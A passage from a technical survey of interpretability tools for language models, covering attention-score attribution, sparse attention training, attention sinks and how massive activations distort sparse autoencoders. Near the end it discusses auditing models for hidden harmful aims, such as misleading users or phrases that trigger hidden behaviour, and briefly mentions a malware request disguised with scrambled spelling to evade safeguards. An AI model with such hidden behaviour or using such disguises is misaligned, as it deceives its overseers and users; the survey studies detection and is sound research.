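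The pattern was much harder to recognize in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the median was 0.27 when they replaced it with each of 51 other African countries. An attention map alone would show a strong link to a meaningless word. Explaining that link requires knowing which features were at "a" and which earlier head put them there.

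Luger and colleagues think suppression is only part of what this head does, because many of its examples don't clearly fit that description. A head's role on one task rarely describes everything it does, so an auditor can't assume that an explanation from one prompt holds on the next.

### Looking for structure without a feature dictionary

Dividing scores into feature pairs depends on having good SAEs. Lee and colleagues avoid this with the comparison of matching and non-matching keys that they used for binding. Keeping other properties as similar as possible, they calculate

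$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

where $q$ and $k$ are now the head's query and key vectors. Whatever is the same in both groups cancels out. Factoring the matrix that remains shows how many dimensions the property takes up, and which ones.

In small heads that Lee and colleagues trained on artificial data, the method found the correct number of dimensions when the head had room for every property. When the head had too little room, properties shared dimensions and the method could not separate them. The researchers also studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories took up one dimension. Swapping these dimensions between two items moved much of the attention from one to the other, but not all of it, so these heads must also use something else.

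The method can also show how much of a score it fails to explain. For the binding heads, Lee and colleagues divided each score into a part from list order, a part from the object's identity and a remainder. An auditor can use the remainder, which includes the effect of any property that nobody thought to look for, to see when an explanation is incomplete.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, don't have to choose any properties in advance. They factor a head's own weights into pairs of directions, called singular vectors, which rewrites the score as

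$$s_{qk} = \sum_m \sigma_m\,(x_q \cdot u_m)(v_m \cdot x_k)$$

A term is large only if the query points along $u_m$ and the key along $v_m$. Franco and colleagues prove that training makes the head's main pair of directions match the one pair of features that attention should depend on, in a simple setting where all features are spread evenly.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the test of whether the directions match them was indirect. If they do match, a few terms should account for most of an attention score. The test used attention heads in Pythia 160M that help the model work out which of two people a sentence refers to. One to four terms were typically enough to explain why a token scored higher than the average of the others. Randomly rotating the directions removed this pattern.

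The largest contributions often came from directions with small $\sigma_m$, so ranking directions by the weights alone would miss them. Someone also has to interpret each direction the method finds, and the evidence that these directions match features in real models is indirect.

### Rules and the words that break them

Another approach, used in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), turns feature pairs into rules about text. The features come from SAEs trained on the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 small. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. About 100 such rules described a majority of the features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's 100 strongest examples with 100 where it was inactive, and left out weak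 activations.

Some rules depend on a word being absent. One feature is active near the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature becomes weaker. Someone describing the feature from its strongest examples would call it a web-address feature and miss the exception, since those examples are unlikely to include "twitter".

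It is unclear how common these distractors are. Friedman and colleagues variously report that over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features have one. In the cases they checked, 5 to 25 percent of the texts that matched a rule also contained its distractor. When they added distracting words to texts that activated first-layer features, each extra copy weakened the activation further. This is good evidence that the effect comes from competition for attention.

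They also found features that depend on counts, such as one that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. A rule about one pair of tokens can't describe such a feature, because the head spreads its attention over many tokens.

### Training a model to use fewer attention links

Instead of explaining a complicated attention pattern, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, train an existing model to use a simpler one. They add a gate to every link between two tokens, which either leaves the attention weight as it is or sets it to zero. Training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a target:

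$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,|G_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

Here $|G_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. When the gate between two tokens is closed, an auditor can be certain that the head copied nothing between them. Ordinary attention weights don't allow this certainty because they can become tiny but never reach zero.

GPT-2 kept only 0.22 percent of its attention links, far fewer than one per token in each head. OLMo 7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44 percent. Both models' losses rose slightly, and OLMo performed about as well as before on most of the benchmarks tested.

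| Measure on GPT-2 | Original model | After sparse training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| Heads needed for 90% of a letter-copying task | 61 | 9 |
| Heads behind 80% of the link from "large" to its opposite, "small" | more than 40 | 5 |

Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90 percent of the influence along a link took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. Computing which components mattered took minutes per graph instead of hours. In the "opposite of large" example, features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys, and features for bracketed text shaped the queries. This broadly agrees with Kamath and colleagues' findings on Haiku naming the opposite of "petit" in French, where weakening the "opposite" features made the model produce synonyms instead.

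However, training changes the model. An explanation of the sparse version applies to the original only if both work the same way, and matching losses don't prove that they do. This matters mainly if the company deploys the original, because an auditor would then have studied a different model from the one in use. Draye and colleagues also tested the attribution graphs only on GPT-2, because training the dictionaries needed for OLMo would have taken too much compute.

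### Competition, inhibition and distance

A large attention score doesn't guarantee a large attention weight, because the softmax compares each score with all the others. Suppose 98 tokens score 0, token B scores 6 and token A scores 10. A gets 98 percent of the attention and B gets 2 percent. If we replace A with another ordinary token, B gets 80 percent, even though its score and the feature pairs that contribute to it haven't changed. The head follows a rule like "attend to A, or to B if there is no A", but we can't identify that rule from any single score. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that their study of individual links would miss logic like this.

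Some large terms in the attention score may have no effect on where the head attends. For example, a query feature combined with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score at every key, which leaves the softmax unchanged. Such a term could still appear at the top of a list sorted by size. Franco and colleagues remove these shared terms by subtracting the average score of the other tokens, but an average doesn't show which competing token mattered most.

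Inhibition is harder to find because it keeps something from happening. Kamath and colleagues can calculate which feature pairs kept a head from attending to a token, but their method doesn't pick out the important cases automatically, so someone has to think to look there. Attribution graphs also show only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features, which familiar names suppress. To explain why a model invented a fact about someone, an auditor may need to know why these features were inactive.

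The simple formula also omits the distance between tokens, which affects the attention score in models with rotary position encoding. Kamath and colleagues ignored position in the Aunt Sally case. If the text had named two aunts and the model had chosen the more recent one, their account wouldn't explain why.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do account for the distance between tokens. They split a model's weight matrices into many simple parts, trained so that only a few are necessary on any input. They then calculate how strongly a query part and a key part interact at each distance. One query part was active at almost every token. It drew attention to the most recent tokens when paired with one key part, and had its strongest effect further back when paired with another that responded mainly to punctuation and line breaks. The model had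 only 67 million parameters and four layers, so it isn't known whether the method works on models as large as those companies audit.

Error terms limit all the methods that rely on a feature dictionary. In the multiple-choice case, they hid part of how the model recognized the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found a worse example in a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. A dictionary is likely to do worst on unusual text, which people often write when they're trying to get around safeguards.

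### Behaviour spread over several heads

Explanations of individual heads assume that a head is a sensible unit to study. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* with multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer using features that can each draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. They treat this as moderate evidence that models spread some behaviours over several heads.

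Bushnaq and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their small model. Researchers would normally call one head in its second layer the "previous token head" because it sends most of its attention to the previous token. But removing the query component that was active almost everywhere greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. These heads also seemed to copy mostly different information, so explaining only the "previous token head" would have missed what the others contributed.

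A month later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a large language model. Under their stricter standard, a behaviour must be hard to interpret in any single head and become clear only when several heads are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour may not qualify, since it is easy to recognize in one head.

Researchers have also tried to replace attention layers with simpler units. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the layers' outputs, but these SAEs can't explain why a head attended to a token. The features they added to attribution graphs were also often easy to guess. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes in a single direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with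 Interpretable Attention* lets users generate graphs with Lorsa heads for Qwen3 1.7B.

A Lorsa head has its own queries and keys, so it offers a way to explain attention that output SAEs lack. But Luger and colleagues point out that the matching between queries and keys can still involve many dimensions at once, which makes it hard to interpret. Simplifying the matching may not work. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features with one query direction and one key direction each, but struggled to match the model's patterns with a reasonable number of active features. Around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't improve it. Some attention may depend on too many dimensions for a short list of feature pairs to describe it.

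## Rare, very large activations and their effect on sparse autoencoders

Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning attention sinks. Their residual vectors usually contain massive activations, a few values that can be thousands of times larger than normal. Very few tokens have these values, but in some models the values account for nearly all of the variance in a layer. A sparse autoencoder learns by reducing its error on that variance, so a few tokens can distort both what it learns and how accurate it appears.

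Engineers noticed attention sinks while trying to save memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that a model storing only the most recent tokens works well until the first few tokens drop out, and then its predictions suddenly become far worse. Keeping just four initial tokens fixes the problem, even though they have almost no meaning.

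### How the model creates and cancels them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. It counts each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as separate blocks, so Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks. In that model, block 14, a feed-forward block, adds extreme values to a few coordinates of the activation vector. These values persist because the middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates. Blocks 70 and 72 then add values of about the same size as block 14's but with the opposite sign, which brings the vector back to a normal range before the model predicts the next token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear suddenly within one layer, and that the vector's direction is stable from then on.

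The feed-forward block in these models computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalized residual vector and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that it has little effect on the tokens that develop massive activations, so for them the output is roughly a product of two linear functions of $h$. In the affected coordinates, a single direction $s$ accounts for most of that product. Coordinate $k$ therefore receives about

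$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, a vector at a random angle to $s$ would produce a value of about $\lambda_k$ on average, while one with $\cos\theta = 0.9$ would produce about 3,300 times as much. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme together and in almost fixed ratios.

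The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always one, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and that map turns its vector towards $s$. Sun and colleagues tested every token in each model's vocabulary in first position, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent developed massive activations. Some full stops and line breaks also develop them later in a text. In early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so their situation is nearly the same as a first token's.

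### How normalization produces a sink

Before each block, these models divide the residual vector by its length and multiply it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Suppose a vector with 4,096 coordinates has two values of 1,000 and the rest are around 1. Its length is about 1,416, so normalization reduces the large values to about 45 and the others to about 0.045, whereas the others would have stayed around 1 without the two large values. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector for each token with massive activations, and anything that distinguishes these tokens from each other is about 22 times weaker than usual.

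Attention computes the token's key from this vector, so the key is also almost the same in every text. According to Sun and colleagues, a head develops a sink when its queries for ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to other tokens' keys. The value vector that the head copies from a sink is usually small, so the head can add almost nothing by attending to it. This would otherwise be difficult because the head's attention weights must sum to one.

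### Whether models need them

Researchers disagree about what massive activations do and, more sharply, about whether a model needs them at all. Sun and colleagues call them "implicit parameters", because the model can use a nearly constant vector much like a learned weight. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* describes sinks as limiting mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations as limiting mixing between sinks and ordinary tokens. These two accounts are compatible, because a constant vector could do both jobs.

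Models that already have these very large activations depend on them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed what one early feed-forward block adds to the start token in Llama 3 8B, and attention sinks disappeared at every depth. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) removed the dominant direction from the output of an early feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B. Prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91, leaving the model useless.

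Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
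| A bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The models in the second and third rows have sinks without very large activations, and the model in the last row has enormous activations with few sinks. None of these changes made predictions worse, as measured by perplexity. A model that has learned to use massive activations fails without them, but a model trained under other conditions learns to perform the same function another way. Perplexity is a narrow test, though, and models with the same perplexity could still differ in particular skills.

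*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) is consistent with the gating result. Its proof concerns tasks where a head must act only when a trigger is present, and a gate gives the head another way to do nothing. Draye and colleagues also reduced sinks by training for sparse attention. Weakening massive activations may help existing models too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports better instruction following and mathematical reasoning after making the vectors of tokens with these activations less rigid.

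Auditors still have to deal with massive activations, because many current models have them.

### Whether they contain information about the prompt

Ignoring these tokens hides content only if they contain something specific to the prompt. In many models, every text begins with the same start token. This token can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is identical in every prompt and can't contain anything specific to one. *BOS Summary* (2026) changes this by editing the attention mask so that the start token can attend to the rest of the prompt. If there is no start token, the first token is an ordinary piece of text, and its vector can contain information only about that piece.

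Delisle and Tan tested whether later tokens contain more, using the first principal component, the direction along which a layer's vectors vary most. In models with massive activations, this direction largely follows the extreme values. They replaced each vector's value along it with an average, taken either over all tokens or over tokens at the same position, and measured the model's prediction loss.

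| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In the first three models, the average for the position works about as well as the true value, so this direction contains almost no information about the prompt that affects predictions. The average works much less well in Pythia and Qwen, probably because extreme values also occur at later positions in those models, and these positions vary from text to text. An average for position 40 would then be too low for some texts and too high for others.

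The values along this direction are also nearly useless for classifying text. A probe that used only their average over a text was right 38 to 40 percent of the time across four tasks on sentiment, emotion and news topics, where guessing would give about 35 percent. A probe that used the whole vector was right 79 to 86 percent of the time, and removing the direction barely changed its accuracy.

The location of massive activations can still depend on the prompt. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found sinks that form partway through a model and can appear anywhere in a text. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one reasoning trace looked ordinary until layer 22, where a feed-forward block turned them into sinks. Their vectors then pointed in almost the same direction as the start token's.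 By layer 19, these tokens already differed in other ways from similar tokens that did not become sinks, so which tokens became sinks depended on earlier computation. The tokens that became sinks were mostly uninformative, and Wong and colleagues leave open whether these sinks affect what the model writes.

A sink can also mark which part of a text other tokens belong to. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) describe a mechanism that adds the same vector to every token that attends to a given sink. This vector acts as a tag that a later head can use to select those tokens. They prove that a two-layer model can use this mechanism to average only the numbers after a separator. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, one head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs fell into groups according to which sink a token attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer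 17.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes mainly from plots of individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of shrinking the model. The method that preserved sinks did better when the prompt included worked examples, but the methods differ in other ways too. They suggest that the first token's sink does act as a constant and that tagging applies to later sinks. Even with later sinks, the tag is in the ordinary tokens' vectors, so a tool that skips the sink could still detect the tag.

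The clearest evidence that sinks can carry content comes from vision models, where the first-token argument doesn't apply because every position can attend to every other. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in the same models. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so attending to them did almost nothing. Others had value vectors of normal length and added the same vector to many positions. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that sinks in an image encoder were strongly associated with a picture's main object, such as a cat.

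Sinks in language models have small value vectors, so they look more like the inactive sinks that Fesser and colleagues describe. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) warns that small vectors can still matter. In models that handle audio and video, setting the largest coordinate of the sinks' keys to zero lowered performance. This shows that the sinks have a function, though a constant could serve the same function.

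In language models, skipping a fixed start token loses no information about the prompt. Skipping every token with a large norm is riskier, because a full stop in the middle of a document can contain information from everything before it. The middle layers would receive that information only weakly while the extreme values are present, but it stays in the residual stream and could matter again after the late blocks cancel those values.

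### How one token can dominate the variance

If 127 tokens in a 128-token text have vectors of length 10 and one has a vector of length 1,000, the squared lengths add up to 12,700 for the ordinary tokens and 1,000,000 for the large one. The large token therefore holds about 98.7 percent of the total. An SAE that reproduced it perfectly and output zeros for all the others would leave only 1.3 percent of the total unexplained. The same token could also dominate a mean or maximum over tokens.

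Delisle and Tan measured this effect in SAEs for ten models. They trained most of the SAEs on each model's middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of up to 128 tokens. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the vector has coordinates, with up to 64 active per token. For most models, they trained five SAEs from different random starting points.

They split the reported error into a part along the first principal component and a part outside it, which they call content. If the component holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

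$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{component}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs reproduced the component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content error is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported error.

| Model | Variance in the component | Reported error | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
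| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

By the reported error, the Qwen SAE is by far the best of these, but it has the largest content error.

The reported error also depends on how researchers divide up the test text. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for Pythia 160M on passages of different lengths. The reported error rose from 2.4 percent with 128-token passages to 11.9 percent with 2,049-token passages, although the content error fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8 percent. Dividing the same text into longer passages leaves fewer first tokens, so the large vectors contribute less to the total. Large vectors can therefore distort comparisons of explained variance between models. Luo and colleagues' ordinary SAEs explained much more of the variance on Pythia 160M than on Gemma 2 2B, but some of that gap could reflect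 large vectors rather than better coverage of Pythia's content.

### Whether dropping the first token is enough

In some models, dropping the first position removes nearly all the effect. The table shows the component's share of the variance, recalculated without that position.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with its usual start token | 96.59% | 2.85% |
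| Llama 3.1 8B, no added start token | 98.24% | 91.25% |
| Pythia 160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

The two Llama rows come from the same model. Without a start token, some later tokens evidently develop extreme values too. Someone who tests the SAE on text with a start token could therefore see almost no distortion, then a great deal when running it on text without one.

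In Gemma 2 2B, dropping the first position reduced the component's share only from 76.5 to 66.7 percent, but dropping all special tokens reduced it to 14.9 percent. Some special tokens with large vectors must have been at other positions, so skipping only position zero would have missed them.

### Why the most important features change between runs

Massive activations also affect which features seem important. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to set it to zero and see how much worse the model's predictions get. Delisle and Tan ranked features this way and checked whether the top 50 reappeared in an SAE trained from a different random start. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match, whereas about 27 would be expected to have no match among 50 features chosen at random.

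The explanation is that an SAE can build one large direction from many different sets of features. Suppose the extreme values lie along $v$ with strength $a$. The SAE could use one feature that points along $v$, or two features tilted by an angle $\theta$ to opposite sides of it:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-), \qquad d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The sideways parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact for every choice of $u$ and every angle below 90 degrees. A TopK SAE limits only how many features are active, so it has no reason to prefer one solution.

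Removing one of the two features leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. At 80 degrees, the squared error is then about $8.3a^2$, compared with only $a^2$ when both are removed. Each feature therefore looks very important when removed alone, even though it represents nothing in the text. In four models that Delisle and Tan checked, removing only the sideways parts of the top features reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage.

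These partly aligned features made up about 1 percent of each dictionary, and almost none reappeared in another run. But in the worst-affected models, they accounted for most of the top-ranked features. Researchers often use such rankings to choose which features to study, so they could end up studying features that arose by chance in training.

Penalizing the features' total strength pushes the SAE toward features that point along $v$, because tilted ones need larger strengths. In GPT-2, a strong enough penalty raised the share of top features that reappeared from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in error. Ordinary ReLU SAEs already have such a penalty, and 95 to 100 percent of their top features reappeared in every model tested. Even so, 73 percent of GPT-2's top 50 were still partly aligned with the component, so the penalty made the ranking more repeatable but not mostly about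 content.

### Removing the component before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the first principal component from every vector, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that reappeared from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. On Pythia 160M, the share rose from 13 to 83 percent with the standard setup. In a smaller experiment on the same model, removing one component raised the share from 4 to 86 percent, while removing 20 raised it to 74 percent, so one direction caused most of the problem.

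The SAE also reconstructed content better, reducing the content error by 34 percent in Qwen and by 1 to 5 percent in the other models. An ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on the component at tokens with large vectors, which left almost none for anything else. In Qwen, it used about 27 of them even at ordinary tokens.

People who already have an SAE can leave the partly aligned features out of the ranking instead. This excluded 1 to 4 percent of features, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 reappeared. The new lists were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each list and edited them to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when a sentence's subject changed. With the new lists, the success rate rose from 0 to 32 percent on Pythia 1.4B and from 0 to 9 percent on GPT-2. It stayed at about 65 percent on Gemma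 2 2B, which barely had the problem.

When Delisle and Tan used 20 features to classify text, removing the component changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. So the ordinary dictionaries already contained most of the information needed for these tasks, and massive activations did more harm to error figures and importance rankings than to classification. Removing the component also didn't make whole dictionaries much more repeatable, since between 44 and 68 percent of all features reappeared whether or not it was removed.

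### How public SAE collections treat these tokens

Several groups have released large sets of SAEs, which handle extreme tokens in different ways. Delisle and Tan compared the content error with the reported error for each set. A ratio near 1 means that the reported error is a fair guide to the content error.

| Collection | Treatment | Content error divided by reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | leaves out start, end and padding tokens | 1.04 to 1.56 |
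| Llama Scope | leaves out the same tokens | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | leaves out the same tokens | 1.35 to 2.20 |
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | centres each vector and scales it to a fixed length | 1.03 |
| Qwen Scope | leaves out vectors with extreme lengths | 4 to 220 on all tokens, about 1.03 to 1.09 after filtering |

Leaving out special tokens works well for Llama but less well for Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason. Removing the start token from the input eliminated massive activations in Gemma 2, but Gemma 3 still had smaller ones.

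This approach leaves the excluded tokens without a dictionary. Excluding start and padding tokens hides nothing about the prompt from an auditor, but an end token can attend to all the text before it. If a model collects information there, these SAEs were not trained on the vectors that contain it.

Filtering activations by length is harder to reproduce. The release doesn't give Qwen Scope's cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. In early and middle layers, all three cutoffs removed about 0.8 percent of tokens, or about one per 128-token passage, so most of the removed tokens were probably first tokens. In a late layer, however, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left the content error at four times the reported value. Anyone using these SAEs has to guess the cutoff, and filtering by length could also remove a full stop or a secondary sink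 in the middle of a document.

An SAE trained without the extreme vectors can fail badly on them. Delisle and Tan tested this by training their own filtered SAEs. On ordinary tokens, these did slightly better than standard SAEs for three models and worse for Qwen. But when they replaced the vectors at all tokens with SAE reconstructions, GPT-2's prediction loss was 5.32 with the filtered SAE and 4.11 with the standard one. A sensible precaution is to keep the model's own vectors at any token the SAE didn't cover in training.

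Scaling every vector to the same length, as OpenAI did, keeps all tokens in the dictionary and stops any one token from dominating the average. But at a token with massive activations, the extreme coordinates still take up nearly all of the fixed length, so representing the other coordinates barely reduces the SAE's error. The fair ratio for GPT-2 also applies only to scaled vectors. In the original units, the same dictionary's content error is 10.9 times its reported error.

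### Rare concepts are a different problem

Massive activations are rare, but they are so large that failing to reproduce them greatly increases an SAE's reconstruction error. Missing a rare concept usually adds almost nothing to the error, because its activation is of ordinary size. In the 128-token example, failing to reproduce the large vector would add about 7,800 to the average squared error per token, while missing a concept with a strength of 3 that occurs once in a million tokens would add 0.000009. Such a concept would also appear only about five times in the five million tokens that Delisle and Tan used for training.

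Larger dictionaries may not solve this, because an SAE can use the extra features to represent common curves, as in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, or common short sequences, as Dooms and Wilhelm found in GPT-2.

Differences between training runs also suggest that SAE dictionaries have gaps. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. If a feature in one SAE has no match in the other, the other SAE either lacks the concept or divides it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that groups of features cover much the same space in different runs even when individual features differ, so many of the apparent gaps may be different divisions of the same information.

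These comparisons reveal little about the rarest concepts, because in their main experiments Delisle and Tan counted only features active on more than about one token in a thousand. A feature for a particular chemical, or for a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour, would usually be active less often than that. In Qwen, removing the first principal component raised the number of features above the threshold from 5,098 to 7,638, so massive activations had probably been taking up capacity in the dictionary.

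An auditor can find massive activations by sorting tokens by the length of their activation vectors. A concept missing from the dictionary is harder to find, because it adds only a little reconstruction error at the few tokens where it occurs. An auditor who already suspects a particular concept can collect examples of it and train a probe, but searching the dictionary's features wouldn't reveal which concept to look for.

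## How complete an audit based on these tools can be

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal activity to find out whether the model has harmful aims or habits that its developers don't know about. Auditors may report a specific problem or report that they found none. The completeness of the audit matters only when they report finding none.

To find a problem, a tool has to work only once. If an SAE feature leads an auditor to transcripts where the model misleads users, it hardly matters what else the SAE missed. A clean result is worth only as much as the audit's chance of finding a problem if there is one. Suppose a model has a hidden problem with probability $p$. If the audit finds such problems with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

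$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If the probability $p$ that a model has a certain type of problem is 10 percent before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 1.1 percent when the audit finds nine such problems in ten, and to 5.3 percent when it finds half. If the tools can't detect this type of problem at all, the probability stays at 10 percent, however many prompts the auditors try.

An audit can also report problems that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Probes, SAEs and attribution methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If an auditor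 searches 32,768 features and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching by accident, about 33 will match. Running the same search on a model without the suspected problem would show how many matches to expect by chance.

### Which gaps affect which tools

A tool can miss information in four ways. It can split the information into pieces that look unrelated, read too few of the positions the information is spread over, ignore how attention routes it, or lose some tokens by dropping them or letting others swamp them. A short passage lost in a long text counts as swamped. In the table, "gap" means the tool misses at least some information in that way, and "smaller" means it misses less than the simplest alternative. "Tested" means an experiment supports the entry, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the tool works.

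| Tool | Splitting | Spreading | Routing | Dropping and swamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token SAE | gap, tested | gap, tested | gap, argued | gap, tested |
| Time-aware SAE | smaller, tested | smaller, tested | gap, argued | unknown |
| Averaged SAE | unknown | smaller, tested | gap, argued | gap, argued |
| Probe, last token | gap, argued | mixed, tested | gap, argued | gap, argued |
| Probe, mean | gap, argued | smaller, tested | gap, argued | gap, tested |
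| Probe, maximum | gap, argued | gap, tested | gap, argued | smaller, tested |
| Probe, softmax | gap, argued | smaller, tested | gap, argued | gap, argued |
| Probe, attention | gap, argued | smaller, tested | gap, argued | gap, tested |
| Probe, rolling mean | gap, argued | gap, tested | gap, argued | smaller, argued |
| Probe, moving average | gap, argued | mixed, tested | gap, argued | smaller, tested |
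| Attribution graph, frozen attention | gap, tested | smaller, tested | gap, tested | unknown |
| Attribution graph with query-key attribution | gap, argued | smaller, argued | smaller, tested | unknown |
| Written description of one vector | unknown | gap, argued | gap, argued | gap, argued |

Only the two attribution graphs have test results for routing. The other tools read only residual vectors, so they may detect what a head copied but miss why it attended to that position.

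The unknown entries for swamping would be fairly easy to fill in. Delisle and Tan's method of separating the error on massive activations from the error on everything else should also work for a time-aware SAE.

Attribution graphs are affected by splitting because they rely on a feature dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. An auditor who followed one "during" feature would miss some cases where the model was about to write the word.

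### Measuring what a tool leaves unexplained

The simplest measure of coverage is reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues' dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent on the outputs of the model's MLPs. Their best dictionary for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5 percent.

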